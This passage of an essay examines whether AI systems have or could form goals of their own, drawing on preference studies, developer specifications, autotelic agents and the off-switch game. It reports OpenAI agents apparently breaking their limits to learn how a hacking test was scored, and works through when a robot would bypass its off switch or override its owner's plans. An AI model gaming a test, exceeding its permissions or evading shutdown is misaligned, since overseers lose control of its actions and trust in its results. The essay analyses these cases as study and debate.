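Learning can resemble either case. If engineers train the machine on a stamp dealer's records and it comes to value stamps, the training has caused the change without giving the machine a reason for it. Learning a new fact may change what the machine does without changing what it values, as the roadworks did for the courier robot. Suppose the machine counts each case of lung disease among the factory's workers as −5, and learns that the coating on its clips causes the disease. It may stop coating them, but it still counts each case as −5.

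The machine would come closer to deciding about ends if it changed the −5 it assigns to lung disease. Suppose it also assigns −10 to a cut finger, and notices that it is treating a cut finger as worse than lung disease. Coherence requires it to change something, but it could either give lung disease more weight or give cut fingers less. If it gives lung disease more weight because the disease leaves people breathless for years, and would not have done so if the disease cleared up in a day, it has revised what it values for a reason.

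A defender of the finality argument would say that the machine must have had a deeper goal all along, such as protecting people in proportion to how badly they could be hurt. That may be true of some machines. But if the machine could revise that goal too, in light of its other concerns, it would have no single goal by which it judged all the rest. People seem to revise their goals in much this way, each time relying on concerns that they might question on another occasion. The argument's defenders regard this jumble of motives as poor design, but it may be what allows people to decide about ends at all. A machine that valued only clips would have no other value by which to judge that goal.

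## Whose goals language-model agents pursue

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may also end up with a jumble of motives, because they learn from a great deal of writing by people who wanted different things. Nobody types in a number for what these models should value, so it is less obvious than it was for the courier robot that people set the standard by which an agent built on them ranks its options, which is step 1 of the argument.

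### An intern with somebody else's research agenda

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (updated July 2026) that "for now" the people operating AI agents mostly specify the goals, and the agents work out sub-goals and plans. If someone asks for a cinema ticket for Friday, an agent might check what's on, read the reviews, take into account which films she likes, and buy the ticket. She didn't ask for most of these steps, but they all serve the goal she set.

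Chai and Railton deny that this division of labour is essential to agency. People and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans, and an agent with more fixed responses is less able to adapt when circumstances change. Popa calls the connection between human goals and AI behaviour inevitable, but if Chai and Railton are right, that connection reflects how people currently build and use these systems. Still, the benefits of flexibility don't show that engineers will build agents that revise their final goals, since few people would want a ticket-booking agent to decide that they should stay at home.

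People also set the goals in AI research, where agents now do a great deal of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

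OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions about ends can be short. "Drop this project" is three words, while the code for the project might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement about who sets priorities is more direct evidence, though the company is describing itself.

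People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows that the agents' behavioural autonomy is limited, but it doesn't show whose goals they pursue. If next year's agents finish the same tasks without help, they could still be working entirely on OpenAI's priorities. A trainee surgeon, however, may need help with every operation and still have her own reasons for becoming a surgeon.

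### A pet parrot or property rights for AIs

An agent might be guided not only by its assigned task but also by preferences that it picked up in training and that nobody assigned. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by making 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options in case it tended to pick whichever came first.

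They then tried to find a utility function that would account for the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a spread of utilities, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model chooses the first of two outcomes then depends on how far apart their means are compared with their combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}},\qquad P(\text{first})=\Phi(z)$$

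Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns $z$ into a probability. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.2, property rights have a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.5. Then $z$ is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If the means were equal, it should choose each option half the time.

The larger the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

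Some of the preferences are ones that no developer is likely to have wanted. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another by fitting a curve for each country, $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate depends only on the difference between their $b$ values:

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

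With $a=1$ and a difference of 2.3, ten lives in the first country count as much as one in the second. Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

This is a problem for step 1. People chose the training methods and much of the data, but presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that a Japanese life was worth ten American ones, and it's hard to see whose interests that ranking serves. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, and suspect this is because they learn from much of the same text. But a ranking doesn't become the model's own just because nobody chose it, any more than the memory fault gave the courier robot a goal of its own.

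People can also change a ranking they didn't set. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios not used in training.

The models' answers also had some of the structure of means and ends. In 20 small scenarios, the researchers asked about starting points with different chances of leading to a good result, such as 70 and 20 per cent. Larger models tended to value a starting point by where it was likely to lead. They also tended to rank futures low if their own strongest preferences had reversed in them, as the finality argument would predict. But Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that present models actively resist such changes.

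### The same question in a school essay

A ranking is a poor candidate for an agent's final goal if it changes whenever the agent gets a different kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task itself. They asked five models to choose between two options, either as a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

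In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six points, such as which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and each point, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of the five contexts. They found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of these 300 tests, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Even for democracy and life expectancy, which have standard measures, the figure was 31 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context.

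In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad ordering of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one. The formula for exchange rates helps explain how both results could occur together. With $a=1$, raising the difference between the two $b$ values from 2.3 to 3.2 raises the exchange rate from ten lives to about 25.

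Trhlik and colleagues argue that the bare question is just another context, rather than a way to see what a model really prefers without the distortion of other contexts. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when the question stood alone and poorer countries more in the video script.

Small changes of wording can also affect what a model chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in particular situations, and varied how the prompts described the same options. For example, a prompt might describe a treatment by how many people it saves or by how many die. The paper reported that such changes could often reverse a model's choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises work by Rozen and colleagues, who likewise found that how consistent a model's values seem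 depends on how researchers ask about them.

But the changes have limits. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) made models choose between competing values, then put them under pressure or criticised one of the values. Under pressure, models tended to favour security and reaching goals over pleasure and exploration. They also gave self-direction less priority, though they defended it when a prompt criticised it. Another language model scored the responses, so its biases could have affected the results, though the researchers checked it against human annotators. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared 150,000 model responses with human survey answers and found that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values. That is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' results, since a model could reliably rank health above entertainment while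 its view of Peru and Kenya depended on what it was writing.

People's preferences also vary with the setting, and nobody concludes that they have none. A teacher may defend a school policy to parents and criticize it to friends. But much of the variation in the models' choices reflects the standards of the user's task, and following those standards is closer to step 2 than to pursuing a goal of the model's own. A model that writes a video script has to speak as the user who will deliver it, and a good ghostwriter would also make different choices for a video script and for a school essay.

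### No extra effort for a favourite cause

The value of punctuality affects which road the courier robot takes, so it does more than predict how the robot would answer a questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences affect their work. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

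Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Its prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without being told which outcome was at stake. If the models worked harder for what they preferred, entries written for top-third outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the contests.

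The researchers made similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of contests the changed version won |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | An outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

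A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to any model's work on any task. The models evidently had room to do better, since the appeal to do well improved their work. It is harder to rule out that they gave no weight to the sponsor's promise because nothing would really happen if they won. Harmful outcomes did lead to worse work, so the models weren't ignoring the stated consequences altogether, but training may have made them respond badly to anything that sounds harmful.

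Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices aren't evidence that its preferences motivate it in other settings. Some other results give more support to the idea that they do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. The preferences therefore seem to influence behaviour somewhat, but much less than one would expect from a final goal by which an agent judges everything it does.

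### Whether ChatGPT wants anything

Even a preference that reliably affected a model's work might not be a desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions for representation in several philosophical theories, but they find the evidence about action less conclusive. The studies of preferences give some reason for doubt, because choosing an outcome in a questionnaire and then ignoring it at work is poor evidence that a model wants that outcome.

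Interpretationists such as Dennett think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They start from the rival idea that a language model is more like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. They think this idea can explain how even a new sentence gets its meaning from human writing. It has more trouble explaining names that a model makes up for new things, because no human text has already connected the name to the thing. Attributing an intention to the model would solve this problem.

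Lederman and Mahowald stress that an interpretationist can attribute beliefs and desires to very simple creatures, so attributing them to a model doesn't imply that it is conscious. Schönecker would reply that a system without feelings can't want anything. No experiment with essays or translations could settle that disagreement.

An interpretationist would attribute to a model the desires that best explain what it does. A desire to save Japanese lives might explain a series of A-or-B answers, but not why a model writes no better when those lives are at stake. A desire to do what the prompt asks would explain why it works better after a strong appeal, and why it writes differently for a newspaper and a video blog. So if ChatGPT wants anything, the best candidate is probably something like being helpful, which is also what its developers trained it to be. It would then be more like Petersen's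 laundry robot than the courier robot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to value

Developers disagree about which goals their models should have, as their published documents show. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, a model was to pursue only goals that followed from the Spec itself and from legitimate instructions by OpenAI, the businesses using its models, and users. It was not to adopt any other goal as an end in itself, including preserving itself or enforcing morality. It could consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but was not to act directly on that aim unless asked.

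Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. The company hopes that Claude will help people because it cares about them, and doesn't want Claude to value obedience for its own sake. It also thinks Claude's values can be its own even though they came from training, much as people's characters come from their nature and experience. But Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down.

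OpenAI wants a model that largely fits Popa's description, with no final goals beyond those people give it. Anthropic wants a model that endorses its values, which would meet Frankfurt's test if the endorsement were real. If a business told a model to be unkind to its customers and no rule forbade this, a model that cared about the customers would still have a reason to be kind, unlike one that had been kind only because of its instructions.

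Neither document shows what training produced. A hospital can put compassion in a job description and still hire a nurse who doesn't care about patients. Asking Claude whether it endorses its constitution wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic trains it on that document and doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right. The guardian robot's owner could have installed the robot's endorsement in the same way. Chai and Railton also point out that such constitutions are written entirely by and for humans. This describes who has a say in the values, but as with the boatbuilder's son, it doesn't settle whose values they become.

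### Breaking in to see how the test is marked

Disobedience might seem better evidence than any document that a machine has its own goals. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their hacking test. They apparently broke the limits set on them to find out how that program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

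The agents did things nobody had authorised, but they seem to have been pursuing a goal the test had given them. Similarly, a student who breaks into an office to read the marking scheme disobeys her school to get the grade it told her to aim for. The break-in shows that she cared more about the grade than about the school's rules, not that she had a different goal.

Making an agent value an assigned goal more can make it less obedient. Suppose the courier robot can raise its chance of arriving on time from 0.7 to 0.9 by speeding, and its program subtracts 5 for breaking the speed limit. If punctuality is worth 20, speeding gains 4 and loses 5, so the robot keeps to the limit. If the company raises the value of punctuality to 30, speeding gains 6 and the robot breaks the law. It does so because its program now gives more weight to the company's own goal, which is the only sense in which the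 robot cares more about that goal.

An agent's goal can come from the rewards its developers chose and still be useless to them. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, not to have them obtain a high score by any means. If training had made high scores their final goal, the agents would have been pursuing something that nobody wanted. That possibility is a fair objection to the claim that everything an agent does serves its developers' interests. But nothing about the break-in suggests that the agents had considered whether a high score was worth having.

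An agent would give better evidence of independent ends if it gave up its score for something that nobody had asked for or trained it to pursue. If an agent discovered that its score no longer counted and kept exploring Hugging Face anyway, the exploration would no longer be just a sub-goal of getting a high score, by the test applied to the trip to the pharmacy. It might still be a habit left over from training, so investigators would need to check whether the agent would stop for a good reason.

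Obedience is just as hard to interpret, because an agent with ends of its own might follow every instruction to avoid being shut down. When Frederick Douglass was enslaved, he similarly handed over his wages to Hugh Auld while planning his escape.

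## What would have to change for machines to decide for themselves

Douglass had ends of his own whether he obeyed Auld or not. If today's machines have none, engineers could try to build some that do. They could have a machine generate its own goals, which would meet the objection that people supply them all. They could also have it judge goals by reasons, since the courier robot can't judge whether a parcel is worth the toll. People could also give machines standing, so that their refusals count and they have to answer for what they do, which would meet Popa's claim that only humans are responsible.

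### Motives on a production line

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sorted everything into a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has features and can do things. It is an agent while it serves a goal, so a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee and only an object when it is unused. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that give rise to goals. The courier robot has a goal but no motivations, so, like the cup in use, it is an agent but not an autonomous one.

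Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe's example of an autonomous agent is a robot in a car factory with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, hunger produces the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, self-preservation produces the goal of pausing. In their account, each motivation has a strength that can be fixed or vary.

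Suppose achievement has a fixed strength of 70, and hunger has a strength of 100 minus the percentage of charge left in the battery. At 40 per cent charge, hunger is 60, so the robot goes on fitting tyres. At 25 per cent, hunger is 75, so it goes to recharge.

Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals on it. But they define its achievement motivation as fixing tyres onto cars, which is what the factory bought it to do. If the factory raised the value from 70 to 85, the robot would work until its battery fell below 15 per cent. The factory no longer sets each goal, but it sets the motivations that produce them, so people still supply the standard by which the robot ranks its options.

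### Choosing what to practise

The tyre robot's motivations largely settle which goals it will have. Other designers leave that more open. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey learners that generate and pursue their own goals, which they call "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". In these programs a goal has two parts, a compact description of what to achieve and a function that scores progress towards it. The learner goes through a loop:

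1. It observes its situation.
2. It picks a goal, such as stacking two blocks.
3. It acts, taking the goal into account at each step.
4. It scores the attempt. It can also score the same attempt against other goals, so that a failed tower may count as a success at putting two blocks side by side.
5. It updates its skills, its stock of goals and its way of picking them, and starts again.

The learner needs a rule for picking its next goal, such as favouring goals on which it is making progress. To measure progress, a robot arm could compare its success rate over its last 20 attempts at each goal with its rate over the 20 before that.

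| Goal | Earlier attempts | Latest attempts | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a mark | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Catch a ball that moves at random | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The arm practises stacking because pushing is too easy for it to learn anything more and catching the ball is too hard. Once it can stack two blocks reliably, it stops making progress on that task and may try three.

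Nobody told the arm to stack blocks, but it would stop stacking as soon as it stopped improving. Stacking is therefore a sub-goal by the test applied to the trip to the pharmacy, and learning progress is the final goal. The designers supplied that final goal indirectly, by choosing to reward progress. Designers also have their own reasons for wanting such learners. Colas and colleagues write that their end objective is "to generate interesting artefacts for us", and they think people will have to judge what is interesting. They count a learner as autotelic even if designers wrote its list of goals and the scoring, as long as it picks from the list itself.

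Strawson's regress shows that no one chooses the basis of all their choices, so it can't be an objection that the arm didn't choose its own measure of interest. The arm's rule does raise an objection, because it drops any goal that no longer brings progress. A girl who takes up chess because she is improving quickly may still love the game at fifty, long after she has stopped improving. Chess has become a final goal for her, and the arm's rule prevents it from gaining final goals in this way. To meet this objection, designers would need to let some goals outlast the measure that first made them attractive.

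### Thirty hours on an island

Agents built on language models can propose goals in ordinary sentences. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one that sets its own tasks. According to the paper, however, such agents are limited by their implementation and only appear to choose their goals.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents nothing in particular to do. They put thirteen copies of an agent, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring for 30 hours. A program told the agent to begin, and told it to continue whenever it stopped. The island reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

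The agents soon set themselves challenges. One built what it called a cathedral, put eight cubes around it, and tried to hop from cube to cube all the way round without touching the ground. Another never reached any of the raised platforms and spent most of its time laying out pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Agents that had spent 30 hours this way generally did better than new agents on four tasks the researchers then gave them, such as building a tall tower in a fixed time. An agent got worse at a task when the researchers deleted its notes on the technique the task needed.

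No reward for progress drove the hopping, so these goals are harder to dismiss as sub-goals than the arm's were. However, a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. A defender of Popa could say that the researchers supplied a vague goal and the agent made it specific, as the nursing-home machine did when it counted the card game as part of being well. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt. This is a sensible check on the file's effect, but it can't rule out that the developers gave the model a taste for exploring when they trained it.

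A better test would be to change the file when the agent is halfway round the circle, to describe it as lazy and incurious. If the agent still finished the circle, and could give a reason that really influenced it, the challenge would no longer seem to depend on the instruction.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) doubts that current agents are curious, arguing that they explore by chance, whereas a curious agent in an open-ended setting would also decide for itself what to try to predict. One agent on the island came close to this when it asked whether a block thrown in mid-jump would go higher, then threw another from the ground at the same settings to compare. This looks more like an experiment than a random throw, though it doesn't show that the agent cared about the answer.

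### Leaving the decision to the owner

A machine that invents goals may still be unable to tell whether they are worth pursuing. Russell wants people to supply that judgement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he criticised what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimises for a fixed objective that people give it. Like King Midas, people may then get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposed that machines should instead pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are.

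Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, worked out why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot is thinking of painting its owner's kitchen yellow. It gives a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −10. It can paint the kitchen, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her either to let it go ahead or to switch it off. If she knows what she likes, the options are worth:

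$$EU(\text{paint})=0.6(10)+0.4(-10)=2$$

$$EU(\text{off})=0$$

$$EU(\text{wait})=0.6(10)+0.4(0)=6$$

Waiting is best because she will stop the robot only if she would hate the colour. This gives the robot a reason to leave the decision to her, even though its only goal is her good. If lightning instead turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch and start painting.

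People make mistakes, though. Let $p$ be the probability that painting is good for the owner, and $e$ the probability that she makes the wrong choice, whichever choice is right. Then

$$EU(\text{wait})=10(p-e),\qquad EU(\text{paint})=10(2p-1)$$

When $p$ is above one half, waiting is better only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, which means the robot should defer only while its owner is less likely than it is to be wrong about the paint. At $p=0.6$, she can be wrong almost 40 per cent of the time and waiting is still better. If the robot studies her taste until $p$ is 0.95, she has to be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. This is close to Raz's account of when the driver should obey the dispatcher.

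Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off using a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a car is taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what they want.

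Designers can't solve this simply by making the robot very unsure about its owner's taste, because a robot that underestimates what it knows will be less useful to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that in their game the robot can learn what its owner wants only by seeing whether she presses the switch. If it could learn this in another way, it might disable the switch, look through her photographs of kitchens she admires, and decide afterwards.

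Even when the design works, it doesn't let the machine judge which ends are worth pursuing. The robot can be uncertain whether its owner likes yellow, but not whether to serve her preferences. Russell's proposal makes machines less likely to pursue the wrong goal by keeping people's preferences as the standard for ranking their options, so step 1 of the argument remains true.

### Ebenezer's diary

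In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, a paper for the CEPE conference on computer ethics, Wright and Sparks (2023) think Russell should have gone further. They want machines to assess which ends are good and to respond to reasons for adopting them. In their view, a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. They don't claim that machines could have autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think requires a freedom that machines may never have.

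Sparks and Wright (2023) develop the idea in another paper, in *Human-centered AI*. They imagine Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects everyone he knows, but whose preferences are consistent. A machine that served those preferences would help him get richer once it had checked that he wasn't confused. A machine designed on Aristotle's model would conclude that his end is a bad one, because the right amount of money is whatever fits with the rest of a good life.

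The off-switch calculation shows why this is worrying. Suppose Ebenezer plans to work through his sister's wedding, and the machine could cancel his appointments. It gives a probability of 0.6 that cancelling is worth +10 and 0.4 that it is worth −10. If these numbers measure what Ebenezer prefers, he can be relied on to know, so waiting for his answer is worth 6. But if they measure what is good for him, he may be wrong, and if he is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1 and cancelling without asking is worth 2. A machine that aims at his good then has a reason to cancel without asking him.

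Sparks and Wright answer that only human beings can have human virtues, and that human feelings are the main evidence of what is good for us, so a machine could never simply ignore what people do and believe. This is a good reason to expect it to consult people in general, but little reason to expect it to consult Ebenezer, because they also say that the machine shouldn't treat the beliefs of obviously vicious people as evidence of what is good for them. They admit that this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. They also recognise that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, and suggest that a thinner standard might be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's, on which the machine would defer to people unless they would harm somebody else.

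Hooker and Kim propose a different limit, under which a robot may grab someone's arm to stop him stealing a phone, because that prevents only the theft, but may not lock him in a cupboard to stop him cheating on his taxes, because that would also prevent many things he is entitled to do. Unless Ebenezer had promised his sister he would come, his plan is coherent and wrongs nobody, so on their principles the machine should not cancel his appointments. It could still decline to help him work that weekend. Sparks and Wright allow for this by distinguishing what a person's objective is, which may be entirely up to him, from whether the machine should assist with it.

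This proposal comes closer than Russell's to answering the complaint that machines can't question their ends, because the machine would have found fault with a goal that somebody gave it. But Hume would ask what standard it used. If programmers picked out some admirable people and trained the machine to predict what those people would do, it would be no more a judge of ends than the machine trained on the nurses' decisions. Sparks and Wright see this danger, and note that the programmers might pick the wrong people. Their own machine would look for what is good for human beings in general, but that would still be its final goal, and it would have no more reason than Aristotle's doctor to question that goal. They therefore ask for less than Totschnig, whose fully autonomous machine could give up its original goal.

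### Refusing and answering for it

Suppose the courier robot could assess ends, and refused to deliver a parcel because it had worked out that the medicine inside was stolen. The company could reset it and send it out again. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. The robot has only the ability to refuse, just as many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions but only one person at a time has the authority.

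Moor drew the distinction to answer the objection that computers don't make decisions because people merely use them to make decisions. He pointed out that Americans use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. This is another reason to doubt that a machine's decision becomes the user's alone when someone uses it.

A company can dismiss a driver who refuses a job, but she keeps her judgement. When the company resets the robot, it removes the judgement that led to the refusal, much as the dean removed Beth's values. Giving the robot the power to refuse would therefore mean letting it say no and also limiting how far its owners may rewrite it.

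A machine wouldn't need legal standing to have goals of its own. The law gave Frederick Douglass almost none, and he was still a full agent. Standing matters more for deciding who is responsible. Companies are a useful comparison here, since the law already lets them own property, make contracts and pay damages.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions if its board understands that dumping waste would poison a village and can stop the dumping. An ordinary courier robot that comes across an injured cyclist faces a choice that matters and controls its own wheels, but it can't judge the options because it can't recognize that the choice matters.

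Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that if a machine did meet conditions like these, it would be inconsistent to deny it rights similar to a company's merely because it isn't human. The rights would have to suit what the machine could do and would bring duties, such as a duty to keep contracts if it had the right to make them. She notes that List and Pettit seemed to reject the parallel because they compared companies with a very simple robot.

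List later took this up himself in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible agents with limited rights. It also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

One weakness of the comparison is that a company does its moral thinking through people. Its directors can feel ashamed, resign or go to prison, but there may be nobody like that inside a robot. Companies could also easily abuse a rule that made robots liable. Suppose the courier company registers its robot as the responsible party and puts 1,000 in the robot's bank account, and the robot then causes a cyclist injuries worth 50,000. The cyclist goes without 49,000 that the company would otherwise have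 had to pay. Fining the robot would be pointless as a punishment, too, unless losing the money affected something it needed or cared about.

### Whether anyone should make the changes

Machines that only serve people's preferences will sometimes serve terrible ones. In Baltimore, a machine devoted only to its owner would have helped Auld catch Douglass. Russell also rejects such machines, and one that counted everyone's preferences would at least have counted Douglass's. But Sparks and Wright point out that whole societies can prefer bad ends, and that slavery would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. A machine able to recognise this would have had a reason to refuse to help Auld, whatever the majority wanted.

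It is less clear that anyone in that society would have built such a machine. If slaveholders had chosen the examples it learned from, it might have decided that slavery was good and been much harder to correct than a machine that deferred to people. The ability to judge ends is valuable only if the machine judges them well. People would have to check this using their own judgement of ends, which may itself need correcting.

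There are also practical reasons for letting machines set more of their goals. Some of the agents on the island discovered an effective technique that the simulator's builders didn't know was possible. A research agent that could decide what was worth investigating might likewise find things nobody would have thought to ask for. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* favours building curious agents, but adds that their curiosity should stay aligned with human interests.

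Moor thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, because we have no further goals by which to check such a decision, and because we want computers to work for our ends and not, for instance, for their own welfare. But he didn't think people must always be able to override a machine. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over, he thought there would be a strong moral case for not letting them take over. His position is the opposite of letting machines question our goals as long as we can switch them off.

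Moor's argument is about people's interests, so it doesn't show that a machine couldn't decide about ends. It also applies less clearly to a machine that decides only its own actions. If the courier robot refuses to carry stolen medicine, it doesn't change anyone else's values, and the company can still send a driver.

That makes a power to refuse safer than a power to act. A machine in Baltimore that could only refuse wouldn't have freed Douglass, but it wouldn't have helped Auld either. But a power to refuse is safer only while people can manage without the machine. If a town has replaced all its ambulance drivers with machines and one refuses to take a patient to hospital, she could die.
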